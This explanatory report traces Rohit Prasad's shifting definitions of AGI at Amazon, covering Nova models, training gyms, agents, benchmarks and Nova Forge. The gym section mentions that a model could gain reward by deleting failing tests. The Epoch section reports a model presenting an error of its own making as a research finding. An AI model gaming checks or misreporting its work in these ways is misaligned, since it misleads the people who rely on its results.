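# Rohit Prasad's public views on AGI while leading Amazon AGI, 2023–2025

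## Prasad's role at Amazon and what he meant by AGI

Rohit Prasad is an engineer and AI executive who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the AI must perform, and Prasad's own wording changed during this period. At Amazon, AGI was also the name of the central team under Prasad that built the company's largest models, which Amazon sells under the name Nova.

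Prasad came to the job through speech technology. He grew up in Ranchi, in eastern India, and took an engineering degree at the Birla Institute of Technology before further study in the United States, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). He then spent nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN Technologies, where he led machine-learning research for the US government and commercial customers. He joined Amazon in 2013, a year before it launched the voice assistant Alexa. He became Alexa's head scientist and took charge of the whole Alexa business in November 2022.

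ChatGPT appeared that same month. In the summer of 2023, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff by email that the company would "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs" (large language models, which learn chiefly by predicting text). Prasad would lead the work and report to Jassy. The trade site Voicebot quoted the leaked email in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program*. In the lines it quoted, Jassy mentioned language models but not AGI. By September, Prasad was calling the team an AGI organisation.

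Amazon released the first Nova models in December 2024. *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* (Goldman, 2024) noted that outsiders had been guessing for almost two years whether Amazon would ever release competitive models. A second generation followed in December 2025. About two weeks later, Jassy announced in a message Amazon published that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025) called the news somewhat surprising, since Prasad had just presented the new models, but also noted two years of press reports that Amazon's AI efforts were behind. Prasad became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's robot maker, on 7 October 2026, according to *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (Reuters, 2026).

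### Foundation models and how they learn

Nova is a family of foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. Developers previously built a separate system for each job. Prasad's ideas about AGI depend on the order in which a foundation model learns things.

The first is pre-training, in which the model takes in an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly tries to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess a little better. Prasad called the result "a token predictor" in Albergotti's *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?* (2023), an interview for the news site Semafor. The model learns a great deal about language and the world from this training, but it will also state falsehoods fluently, which is known as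 hallucination. Prasad attributed hallucination to token prediction as well, because a predictor produces a likely continuation, and likely continuations are sometimes untrue. Developers often add a further round of prediction on more selective data, called mid-training.

Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, something scores them, and the training program shifts the model towards whatever earned a high reward. In December 2025, Prasad said on theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that a company that has trained one version of Nova on its own data can fairly easily reuse that data on the next version for prediction and supervised fine-tuning. He said reinforcement learning is harder to carry over because the feedback came from customers reacting to what the old model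 did, and the new model behaves differently. He called this an open scientific problem.

Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. A product such as Alexa also involves grounding, which means tying the answers to facts about the user's situation. Prasad gave Semafor the example of a person who says "it's hot in here". A language model in a web browser might suggest going to the beach, but Alexa should take into account that the house has a connected thermostat and offer to turn the temperature down by five degrees.

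### The definitions in order of date

Prasad's earliest definition of AGI in this role also comes from the Semafor interview, which took place a week after Amazon unveiled home devices with generative AI. He told Albergotti that AGI means AI that is "capable of any tasks that you want it to do", is multi-purpose by nature, and "can essentially learn with minimal human input". He added that humans were "still the highest echelon of generalized intelligence", though that was changing.

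Prasad plainly didn't mean "any tasks" literally, which would include physical work such as plumbing, because he went straight on to describe Alexa as one of the biggest manifestations of AGI. He said millions of customers wanted it to do everything, and each wanted it slightly differently. Yet in his next answer he called the language models behind the new Alexa only a "waypoint" toward generalized intelligence. Within a few minutes, he had used AGI to mean a distant goal, the name of his department, and something customers already had at home. Those uses are consistent if AGI comes in degrees and Alexa was an early, partial case, which is probably what he meant. However, he didn't say how capable an AI would have to be to count fully as AGI.

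Prasad's next statement was even vaguer. *Rohit Prasad* (Chow, 2024), a short profile for TIME's list of influential people in AI, reported that AGI was his "north star". The profile's definition of AGI, an AI as smart as a human, is Chow's own and doesn't closely match anything Prasad is on record as saying before or after. Asked about timing, Prasad wrote in an email that the number of years to AGI was not important. "What matters is the journey that drives us," he wrote, describing that journey as the pursuit of advanced, trusted and sustainable AI "that anyone, anywhere can use with minimal effort".

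Prasad's refusal to give a date was consistent with his not having set a threshold for AGI. It was also convenient, because Amazon had yet to release a Nova model in September 2024 and Chow described the company as trailing Microsoft and Google. Any date would have raised the question of whose AGI it would be. His email doesn't show which reason explains his refusal. It does show that "minimal", which in 2023 described the human input a model needs to learn, had come to describe the effort a person needs to use one, a change that matters for what came later.

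Prasad became much more concrete in October 2025, when he described Nova Act at a summit held by the venture capital firm Madrona. Nova Act is Amazon's product for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, in this case mostly in a web browser. According to Madrona's *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, he said it mattered because of the question of whether an AI working through a computer could do "everything you and I can do at expert level". He called that ability "a particular milestone". The interviewer's write-up adds that he saw it as a milestone towards AGI, which implies that AGI itself lay beyond it.

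Two months later, Prasad offered what he had called a milestone as a definition of AGI. On theCUBE, the host, John Furrier, told him that Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of the data company Databricks, had said he would have called today's chatbots AGI if he had seen them five or six years earlier. Furrier asked whether the goalpost was moving. Prasad answered that there was a practical, "technically grounded" definition. "AGI is what you and I can do with computers at an expert level," he said, multiplied across many fields of expertise. He called the result "one form of AGI" without explaining the qualification. Later in the conversation, he said that people are good at finding the right tool for a task and also make new ones ("That's our power"), and that he wanted AI to be able to do both.

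### Generally intelligent, and general intelligence

In the same interview, Prasad said he wished people would focus "on the generally intelligent, not the general intelligence". "Generally intelligent" describes a useful quality that a system can already have, while "general intelligence" names a thing that somebody might one day build, so people argue about whether it has arrived.

Prasad used schooling to explain general intelligence. He told Furrier that "you and I" became generally intelligent by going through high school, college and graduate school, and then specialised. We could specialise efficiently, he said, only because our general education had taught us to use tools and build new ones. When Furrier restated this as people already specialising in college and graduate school, Prasad corrected him. He said people are still learning in general until the end of graduate school, and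 specialise most when they are working and doing "economically valuable activities".

In Prasad's analogy, the graduate is Nova, the base model, which he said "is a generally intelligent model", and the job is a customer's data and workflows. By that account, Amazon was already selling general intelligence, in his useful sense, in December 2025, while AGI as a "scientific pursuit" was still in the future. The analogy is a reasonable description of how pre-training and post-training relate, because a model that has learned language, arithmetic and some common sense needs far fewer examples to learn a new task than one that starts from nothing.

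The schooling analogy fits less well with Nova Forge, the service he was there to launch. Amazon announced it that day as a way for companies to mix their own data into Nova's training from the early stages, and Prasad told Furrier that "you always want to bring the learning to the earliest stages". In the analogy, this would be like teaching a child a profession alongside the alphabet. Customers blend their data with general data that Amazon supplies, so the model still gets a broad education, and Prasad said that models trained on narrow data alone tend to lose what they knew before. But specialized learning no longer has to follow general learning, and the analogy explains why a base model is valuable better than it explains why a customer should want to add data during that model's training.

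### How well the definition holds up

Prasad's definition of AGI remained broad, covering any task in 2023 and many domains of expertise in 2025. The 2023 definition also included learning from little human input. By December 2025 he had dropped this from the definition, but he included it in his list of what language models still lacked, asking how a model could improve "on its own with limited input". He also told Furrier that learning to learn was the most powerful thing in AI. Under the later definition, a system could qualify as AGI without being able to learn from little human input. For example, an AI that performs at expert level on a computer because its makers spent heavily on examples for every profession would meet the 2025 definition but not the 2023 one.

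Prasad narrowed the kind of task that AGI would cover, from any task to any task that a person does with a computer. AI would reach the physical world "over time" through robotics, he said, "but we are still early in that". Ten months later he was running Boston Dynamics, a robot company. His statement on joining, reproduced in INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026), is about "Physical AI", the company's term for AI that acts through machines in the real world, and does not mention AGI. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, pointed out that Prasad's background is mainly in AI and that his nearest experience to robotics is putting AI software into a physical product.

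Prasad also raised the standard between 2023, when he specified no level of skill, and 2025, when he asked for an expert's. It is not clear who "you and I" are, since one person at a laptop is an expert in only a field or two. If the AI must be an expert in many fields at once, as Prasad's multiplication suggests, it must match a large firm's whole professional staff, which no human being does. If he meant only that it should match an expert in whichever field someone tries, the standard depends on how many fields count as many.

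Prasad's descriptions of AGI changed closely in step with Amazon's products. He described it as whatever a customer might ask Alexa to do when Amazon was launching home devices, and as office work when it was launching browser agents and model-building for companies. This does not show that the products dictated the definition, since someone who believed in the definition would have built those products. Because his descriptions changed, no single one should be treated as a settled theory, and Prasad never presented them as one.

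Right after calling his definition technically grounded, Prasad said that this form of AGI was "not very measurable and that's okay in my mind". The same week, he told the newsletter Sources that none of the usual benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models, were real (*Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet*, 2025). On theCUBE, he proposed asking instead whether the technology makes people's lives better and their companies more profitable. He would consider it a success if a 16-year-old used Nova Forge to build "this next magical application". He said the success criterion for AGI was "how easy it is for everyone to build their dreams".

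That criterion measures access. If Amazon halved the price of Nova Forge and simplified its menus, more teenagers would build applications, and AGI would count as closer even though no model had become more capable. If a laboratory had a model better than every human expert but kept it in-house, that model would not count at all. Prasad could fairly reply that access and capability are connected, because a more capable model can work from vaguer instructions and so requires less skill from the user. He could add that an AI nobody can use changes very little. Both points are true, and they make ease of building a fair test of whether AI is doing people good, but it is weak evidence at best that an AI can do what an expert does at a computer.

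What Prasad described was easier to measure than he acknowledged. A tester can give the same computer work to people and AI systems, on equal terms, and time them both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does much the same. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's main measure as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research and development, and reported rapid improvement that is getting harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some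 abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so supply the reward.

On work of that kind, the models of late 2026 were moving quickly towards Prasad's description of December 2025. Even a long time horizon would not settle that they had reached it. First, a model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and an employer would replace an expert who failed that often. Second, the horizons themselves are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's method to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found the speed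 of the trend much better established than its current level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be as short as about four or as long as 23.

Models still fall short of the expert standard on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's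 original set.

Half of Prasad's definition of AGI was the ability to make new tools, which he called our power, and an evaluation is a tool. Late-2026 models routinely write working software tools when someone tells them what the tool should do. Deciding which tools are worth having is harder for them, and harder for anyone to score. Prasad also asked for ability in "many different" fields. METR's tasks come mostly from software and AI research, so they don't show how well the same models would do in accounting or architecture.

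## How he expected AGI to be reached

Prasad never published a plan for reaching AGI, but a rough one can be pieced together from his remarks at different events. It started with language models, which would improve by doing more computation for each answer, learn to handle speech, images and video, and learn to carry out tasks by practising them.

### What language models still lacked

In September 2023, Prasad told Albergotti that large language models "aren't the endpoint". Asked whether they would simply get bigger and more capable, he said that size mattered but that the way they learned was "still primitive". He named three limits. Models didn't have infinite memory. They couldn't really compute without a tool such as a calculator, so they would tend to guess when asked to multiply two long numbers. They could reason over a few steps by writing them out (chain of thought), but not on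 a large scale.

His list on theCUBE in December 2025 covered how a model uses memory, handles long context (the material it can take into account at once), and does "self-learning". It no longer included computing or reasoning. Developers had largely solved the computing problem by giving models tools, as Prasad had suggested in 2023. They had eased the reasoning problem by training models to reason at length before answering, and Prasad described Nova 2 Pro, one of the models he was launching that day, as "all reasoning based".

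Memory was on both lists. Context windows have grown since then, and Ergo, a language model that Amazon released in December 2026, can take in about a million tokens, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. But the model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless other software saves it and feeds it back in, so a large context does not give it lasting memory. Self-learning was new to the later list, though it had been part of his 2023 definition of AGI.

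Prasad seems to have used "waypoint" to mean that developers would reach AGI by adding to language models, not that something else would replace them. In 2023 he talked about how to "augment" a model with memory. In 2025 Furrier asked him whether returns were diminishing on the transformer, the network design behind these models. Prasad said that scaling would continue to bring gains, and he did not name a successor to the transformer.

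### Whether progress had hit a wall

In December 2024, a week after Amazon released the first Nova models, Jeremy Kahn asked Prasad at a Fortune magazine event whether language models had stopped improving, which many people in AI were debating at the time. Prasad said the gains had come first from pre-training and then from post-training, and "now it's shifting to inference". Inference is when a trained model produces answers, and a developer can improve those answers by letting the model do more work on each one, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning and check it.

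OpenAI's o1 already worked this way. Kahn asked if Amazon was building something similar, and Prasad wouldn't say. He said Amazon wanted "more utilitarian reasoning" as well as the mathematical kind, so that an agent could call an Uber or make a reservation. Such tasks aren't intellectually demanding, he said, but they take a lot of world knowledge.

There are two versions of his best-known line from that day. In the event's transcript, he says, "Every time we come close to a wall, there's a new invention." Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's top AI exec says industry concerns ... are overblown*, quoted the last words as "a new dimension". The transcript has spelling mistakes typical of automatic transcription, so it doesn't settle which word he used. The choice affects the meaning, because a new dimension is something else to scale up, as inference was in 2024, whereas an invention is an idea that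 nobody has had yet and that can't be scheduled. Prasad's own example fits "dimension" better. A year later, he said that the AI community always "found a different way", which fits either.

In both versions he was arguing from past experience. He said performance shifts upward "sometimes every decade, sometimes every five years, every three years". A company that has to wait ten years for the next shift has, in practice, stalled, so his argument gives reason to expect stalls to end but little evidence about whether one is coming. He was right in the short run. Simular (2025), the maker of the leading agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer, reported that December that the best score had risen from around 20% to 72.6% in about a year.

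The answer also suited Amazon. If progress depends on doing more computation per answer, the price of computation matters more, and Prasad had just told the audience that Nova models cost 75% less than the best comparable models on Amazon's cloud. By December 2025 he was a little more guarded, telling theCUBE, "Do we hit a wall over time? Maybe," before adding that he was very optimistic.

### Speech, images and video

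Voice assistants traditionally used one program to turn speech into text, another to work out a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud. This loses information, because a transcript doesn't record whether the speaker sounded amused or upset. Prasad told Albergotti that the new Alexa joined these stages more tightly. If the Red Sox, his favourite team, had won, the language model could pass that on to the voice software, which would sound joyful. He said a single speech-to-speech model was "still in the lab". Amazon had one, Nova 2 Sonic, on general sale by December 2025.

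The first Nova family, in 2024, had separate models for different tasks. One handled only text, three took in text, images and video and replied in text, and two generated images or video. Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon previewed in December 2025, was a single model that could reason over text, images, speech and video, and produce both text and images. Prasad gave the example of a company making an advertisement, which could now use one model instead of coordinating several.

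Furrier asked how hard it had been to unify the different types of input, and Prasad said, "Very hard." He explained that speech and video unfold over time, so the model has to encode when things happen as well as what they are, then merge this with the other inputs into something coherent. Suppose someone films a shelf and says "not that one, the one next to it". Unlike with a captioned photograph, the model has to match the words to the object that was on camera at a particular moment.

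Prasad's reasons for this were about product uses, such as advertisements and answering shoppers who ask how many pockets a pair of trousers has. He didn't argue that AGI requires any of it. His 2025 definition of AGI as expert-level computer work partly supports that claim, though, because people at a computer work from what they see on the screen, so an AI that matched them would probably need to understand images. It wouldn't need to generate them itself, since it could use an image generator as a tool, and Prasad counted tool use as part of general intelligence.

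### Agents that learn by practice

Prasad's account included agents from the beginning. In 2023 he expected many specialised agents, for a law firm or a travel company, alongside "super agents" such as Alexa that do many different things. He still called Alexa a super agent in 2024 and 2025. On theCUBE he described an "internet of agents" that would deal with one another on people's behalf, and said that building them depended on pursuing AGI "in a practical way". Two months earlier, he had put it the other way round, presenting an agent product, Nova Act, as a milestone on the way to AGI. Both can be true if better agents and more general models each help to produce the other, though he didn't say this explicitly.

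At Madrona's summit in October 2025, Prasad said Amazon was using its internal services and applications as "reinforcement learning gyms", GeekWire reported. A gym is a software environment where a model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts. He said he strongly believed that models learn fastest in "real-world environments with the applications that are built across Amazon". The aim was a more general system that "can learn a new task with minimum input".

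Upgrading old software to a newer version of the programming language Java shows how this could work. Prasad named such upgrades as the sort of "muck" he wanted AI to do for him, but Amazon hasn't disclosed a gym for them, so this example is hypothetical. The gym gives the model a copy of an old program and tells it to make the program run on the new version. The model changes a setting, tries to build the program, reads the error messages, replaces a function that no longer exists, and tries again. When it stops, a checker builds the program and runs its tests. The model gets a reward only if everything passes. After many attempts on many programs, the model becomes more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to rewards. The checker must also confirm that the tests are still there, because otherwise a model could earn the same reward by deleting a failing test as by fixing the fault.

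Amazon's disclosures concern simpler work in a web browser. *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, published by Amazon Science in January 2026, gives the example of sending an email. The agent gets its reward only if the database contains exactly one new email and no unrelated record has changed. Appearing to click the button earns no credit. By then, Amazon had built gyms covering dozens of kinds of application and thousands of tasks.

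These gyms differ somewhat from Prasad's description. The research group behind Nova Act called them "synthetic environments" in Amazon AGI Lab's *Building AI agents that actually work*, and said they imitate customer databases, travel sites and project management tools. Imitations are useful because a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy a $5,000 item, according to Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* (2026), and because real websites change overnight. Prasad may have meant other gyms, or copies of internal applications. But if copies are enough, Amazon's advantage is smaller than he implied, since any well-funded company can build an imitation travel site.

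Another difficulty with the method is that a browser task can take hundreds of steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps were good. If an agent does 90 things correctly and then ruins the task, punishing the whole attempt can train away the 90 good steps. The AGI Lab therefore suggests giving partial credit for progress where a checker can recognise it. It also suggests concentrating on tasks the agent completes about 30% to 70% of the time, because agents learn little from tasks they always pass or always fail.

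Gyms reduce the need for worked examples, but people still have to put a great deal of effort into designing the environments, tasks and checkers. Whether gyms lead to the general learner Prasad wanted depends on how well skills carry over to tasks nobody built a gym for. The AGI Lab found some evidence that they do, as extra training on mathematics and coding alone improved a model's performance on web tasks. A model without this training kept scrolling in search of customer reviews and gave up, while the trained model was more likely to work out which menu the reviews would be under. The lab published these gains only as relative improvements on its own tests, so it's hard to tell how large they were.

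### Nova Act and the last stretch

Prasad warned at the Madrona summit that turning a good demonstration into a dependable product was the hard part. According to Madrona's account, he said the first 80% is "super easy" with a foundation model, "but the next 10% is incredibly hard". He had seen this with Alexa, whose new version Amazon announced in September 2023. Fifteen months later, he still couldn't give a release date. Del Rey attributed the repeated delays partly to the time the assistant took to respond.

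Nova Act is the best test of his approach, because Amazon trained it in gyms and marketed it as reliable. Amazon released the first version as a research preview in March 2025. In *Introducing Amazon Nova Act*, Amazon AGI Lab conceded that agents given a high-level goal "still require constant human hovering and supervision". To address this, the lab had developers break a job into small commands, such as searching or checking out. It reported scores above 90% on internal tests of interface elements that other models struggle with, including date pickers and drop-down menus.

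It also published comparisons, which it ran itself, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-using agent. On a test of finding and using text on a web page, Nova Act scored 0.939 against 0.900 and 0.883. It also scored highest on a test with icons. It came last on GroundUI Web, with 0.805 against 0.825 and 0.823, although the announcement called its performance on that test "best-in-class". These tests measure single actions, and small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

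When Nova Act went on general sale in December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promised "over 90% task reliability at scale" in *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act*. AWS was more careful in *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), its technical guide to the service's uses and limits. There it gave no overall success rate and told customers to measure reliability on their own workflows. It capped tasks at 100 steps and sessions at 30 minutes, and advised having a person check sensitive operations such as payments. It also warned that Nova Act has no built-in knowledge of a company's internal tools.

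Even if the 90% figure is right, one task in ten fails. David Luan, who then led the AGI Lab, had said in VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* that if an agent deletes your database "one out of ten times" when you ask it to update a record, you'll probably never use it again. The kind of failure matters as much as the rate, because an agent that stops and asks for help is much less of a problem than one that deletes a database. Amazon hasn't published a breakdown of failures by kind, but it has since described 90% as the point at which automation becomes useful to businesses. Bryan Silverthorn, Luan's successor, said the next challenge was the gap between what businesses trust agents to do under supervision and what they trust them to do alone.

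Other companies' agents have come closer to Prasad's milestone of expert-level work through a computer. In December 2025, Simular reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld, just above the human baseline of 72.36%. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the top agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But the human baseline is well below what one would expect of an expert in each program, and success on a benchmark task doesn't show that an agent is safe to leave alone with a live system. In June 2026, Anoop Deoras, AWS's director of applied science for agentic AI, warned about companies that deploy agents without proper guardrails (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We may be flying blind'*).

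### The model factory

Prasad told the Madrona audience that his team no longer worked on one model at a time and was building a "model factory" that could "release a lot of models at a fast cadence". Amazon had released eight Nova models in eight months. He said there was "no one model that does everything really well". For each release, the team decided which abilities mattered most, such as using software tools or writing code, and accepted weaker results elsewhere. Prasad said this helped the models improve faster.

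Offering a range of models is a sensible way to serve customers with different needs, but it fits poorly with pursuing AGI. A truly general model would leave little reason to offer others, except as cheaper and faster versions. Maintaining a range also spreads a company's computing power and researchers over many projects.

Amazon abandoned much of the Nova range within seven months of Prasad's departure. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped developing the high-end Nova Premier, Omni and its image and video generators, and kept them running only for existing customers. Amazon also shut the AGI Lab. It moved the resources to a single new flagship model under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined from the robotics startup Covariant. Nova Act survived, as did Nova 2 Sonic, according to 李, in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in"旗舰大模型"*, a Chinese report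 whose headline attributes the cuts to limited computing power.

The new model was Ergo, which Amazon built for software engineering and agents. Ergo reads and writes only text, so Amazon's flagship no longer handled the mix of speech, images and video that Prasad had been proud of in Omni. Anyone can download and modify Ergo. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, quoted Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that Ergo keeps Amazon in the competition but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

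Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them at the first attempt, more than any other downloadable model Amazon tried. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 80.8%. Amazon hasn't said how much Ergo practised on internal applications, so this isn't a clean test of Prasad's gyms. Still, the higher scores of the two outside models suggest that having the applications in-house matters less than he thought.

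## Usefulness over benchmarks, and how Amazon presented its AGI work

Prasad thought AGI was hard to measure, so he judged the progress of Amazon's models by their usefulness. In late November 2025 he told Alex Heath, who writes Sources, that a real comparison would require every developer to use the same training data. The tests would also have to be "completely held out", meaning that no developer could train on the questions. He said neither was happening and test results were "getting noisy".

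He was much milder a few days later, in a broadcast interview on the day Amazon launched Nova 2. He said public benchmarks were a good indicator but not sufficient, and that accuracy, cost and speed in a customer's own setting mattered most. A test that isn't real can't also be a good indicator, so one of these statements was an exaggeration, probably the first. Amazon kept citing benchmarks to sell Nova, and the milder view was enough to support his argument.

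### How good the argument was

Prasad was right to want held-out tests. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can train on thousands of similar ones. David Luan of Amazon's AGI Lab had made this complaint to Heath in August 2025, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He called benchmarking "just people studying for the exam" and compared it to the years when camera makers competed on megapixels, a poor measure of photo quality. Some benchmarks are also badly made. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

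The demand for identical training data is harder to defend. It makes sense for a scientist comparing two training methods, but a company buying a finished model benefits from a better model even when the improvement comes from the data. Nova Forge, which Prasad was promoting that week, improves a model by giving it data that nobody else has, so by his own rule nobody could fairly compare a Forge model with any other model.

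Heath (2025), in *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*, pointed out that the argument was "convenient for Amazon", whose previous flagship Nova model ranked 79th on LMArena when he and Prasad spoke. LMArena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because visitors bring their own questions, there is no answer key to leak, so Prasad's point about held-out tests mostly doesn't apply. He could have objected that voters reward a pleasant style, or that few ask about anything like a company's workflows.

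Amazon did not follow Prasad's advice to ignore leaderboards. Goldman reported that when Amazon launched the first Nova models in December 2024, it called them "as good or better" than rivals on many benchmarks, though not all. The day after the Nova 2 launch, Mark Andrews of Amazon told an audience that the new models performed comparably to many other leading models on industry benchmarks. His colleague Karan Bhandarkar then cited a shopping version of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and language understanding. Both remarks are in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of the session.

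Amazon's preferred measure was price-performance. Amazon (2025) called Nova 2's price-performance "industry-leading" across tasks from reasoning to writing code. But measuring price-performance still requires some kind of performance test.

Better evidence for Prasad's doubts came a year later from Epoch AI, which had no model to sell. Epoch gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. An ordinary benchmark can miss mistakes like the one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment. It set the output limit so low that 22%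 of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which those two models were close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable at 164, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in software. The index was therefore a fair guide in October to how the pair would do at Epoch's work overall, but it no longer was in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again roughly tied on the index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the hand-graded work. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

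A company comparing the two models' index scores would have seen little reason to prefer either. This supports Prasad's launch-day statement that benchmarks are an indicator but not enough. It doesn't support what he told Heath, because Epoch's exercise is itself a benchmark, with set tasks and a marking scheme, and it was informative even though the models had different training data. The exercise is small and reflects one employer's needs, so the gap could be quite different at a bank or a hospital. Amazon's best reply to Heath would have been to publish Nova's results on similar work.

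### How Nova Forge works

Prasad attributed the gap between benchmarks and work to general models lacking knowledge of the customer's business. He told theCUBE that companies had three imperfect ways to fix this. They could lightly adjust a finished model, which adds little knowledge. They could train an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, but they wouldn't have the data its developer used. Or they could build a model from scratch, at a cost few can afford.

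Forge starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through its training. Amazon offers checkpoints from the end of pre-training, mid-training and post-training. Bhandarkar told customers to choose by the amount and type of data they had. A company with a vast archive of raw text should start from the pre-training checkpoint. One with a moderate amount, or with worked examples of how its experts reason, should start from the mid-training checkpoint. One with a small set of questions and good answers can fine-tune the post-training checkpoint.

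Andrews used a skin clinic as an example. General medical knowledge, of the kind found in *Gray's Anatomy*, goes in during pre-training. Material on skin disorders goes in during mid-training, and the clinic's own treatment procedures come last.

The starting point matters because of the learning rate, which controls how much the training program changes the model after each example. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles. A large archive added after that has little effect if the rate stays low and a disruptive effect if the customer raises it again.

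The customer next decides how much of its own data to mix with data that Amazon selected. Amazon suggests proportions, which the customer can change. The mixing is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. AWS lists following instructions, reasoning and broad knowledge among the abilities at risk.

Forgetting happens because a model stores all its skills in the same set of numbers. If the clinic trains only on dermatology, the program changes those numbers in whatever way best predicts text about skin. Training doesn't penalize a change that ruins the model's arithmetic, because the dermatology text contains no arithmetic. If the clinic mixes in general text that includes arithmetic, the model makes errors on it and the program adjusts the numbers to correct them. This protects only the skills that the general text exercises, and every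 general example uses computation that could have gone to dermatology. Andrews said Amazon had "solved" forgetting, but Bhandarkar's word, "mitigate", is more accurate.

Customers can also supply their own reinforcement learning environments. For example, a drug company can run the molecules the model proposes through its own simulator and send back a score as the reward. Cosine AI, a London start-up, helped Amazon design this feature and used its own coding tools to judge the model's attempts.

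In the broadcast interview, the host said Forge cost $100,000 a year. Prasad didn't dispute the figure and called it minuscule compared with what customers got, though it would be a lot of money for the 16-year-old he hoped would use Forge.

### What Reddit found

Reddit was Amazon's main example. It had been using separate models (six, according to Prasad) to find posts that broke its rules, and wanted a single model that understood the site, which it could train on 23 years of moderation data. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, told Heath that the model should be able to apply the common rule "Don't be a jerk". When asked whether it mattered that Nova wasn't a top model on benchmarks, Slowe said that what counted was "the Reddit expertness of the model".

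Rosa Català, an engineer at Reddit, gave the figures at the session that Kazuya transcribed. Reddit began with supervised fine-tuning, moving from simple moderation decisions to harder ones. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, rose by 16. Reddit then went back to the pre-training checkpoint and mixed its own data with Amazon's. The resulting model missed 25% fewer threats.

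These are substantial improvements, but the gains in precision and recall came from fine-tuning, which many companies offer. Only the reduction in missed threats came from early access to the model's training, which is what Forge added. Slowe told Heath that Reddit had run another pre-training job the week before and that it looked promising, so the pre-training work was still at an early stage.

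Reddit's figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from Forge and how much from Reddit's data. To find out, someone would have to train another company's model on the same data and compare the two. Prasad's demand for identical training data makes sense here, because Amazon is selling a way of training.

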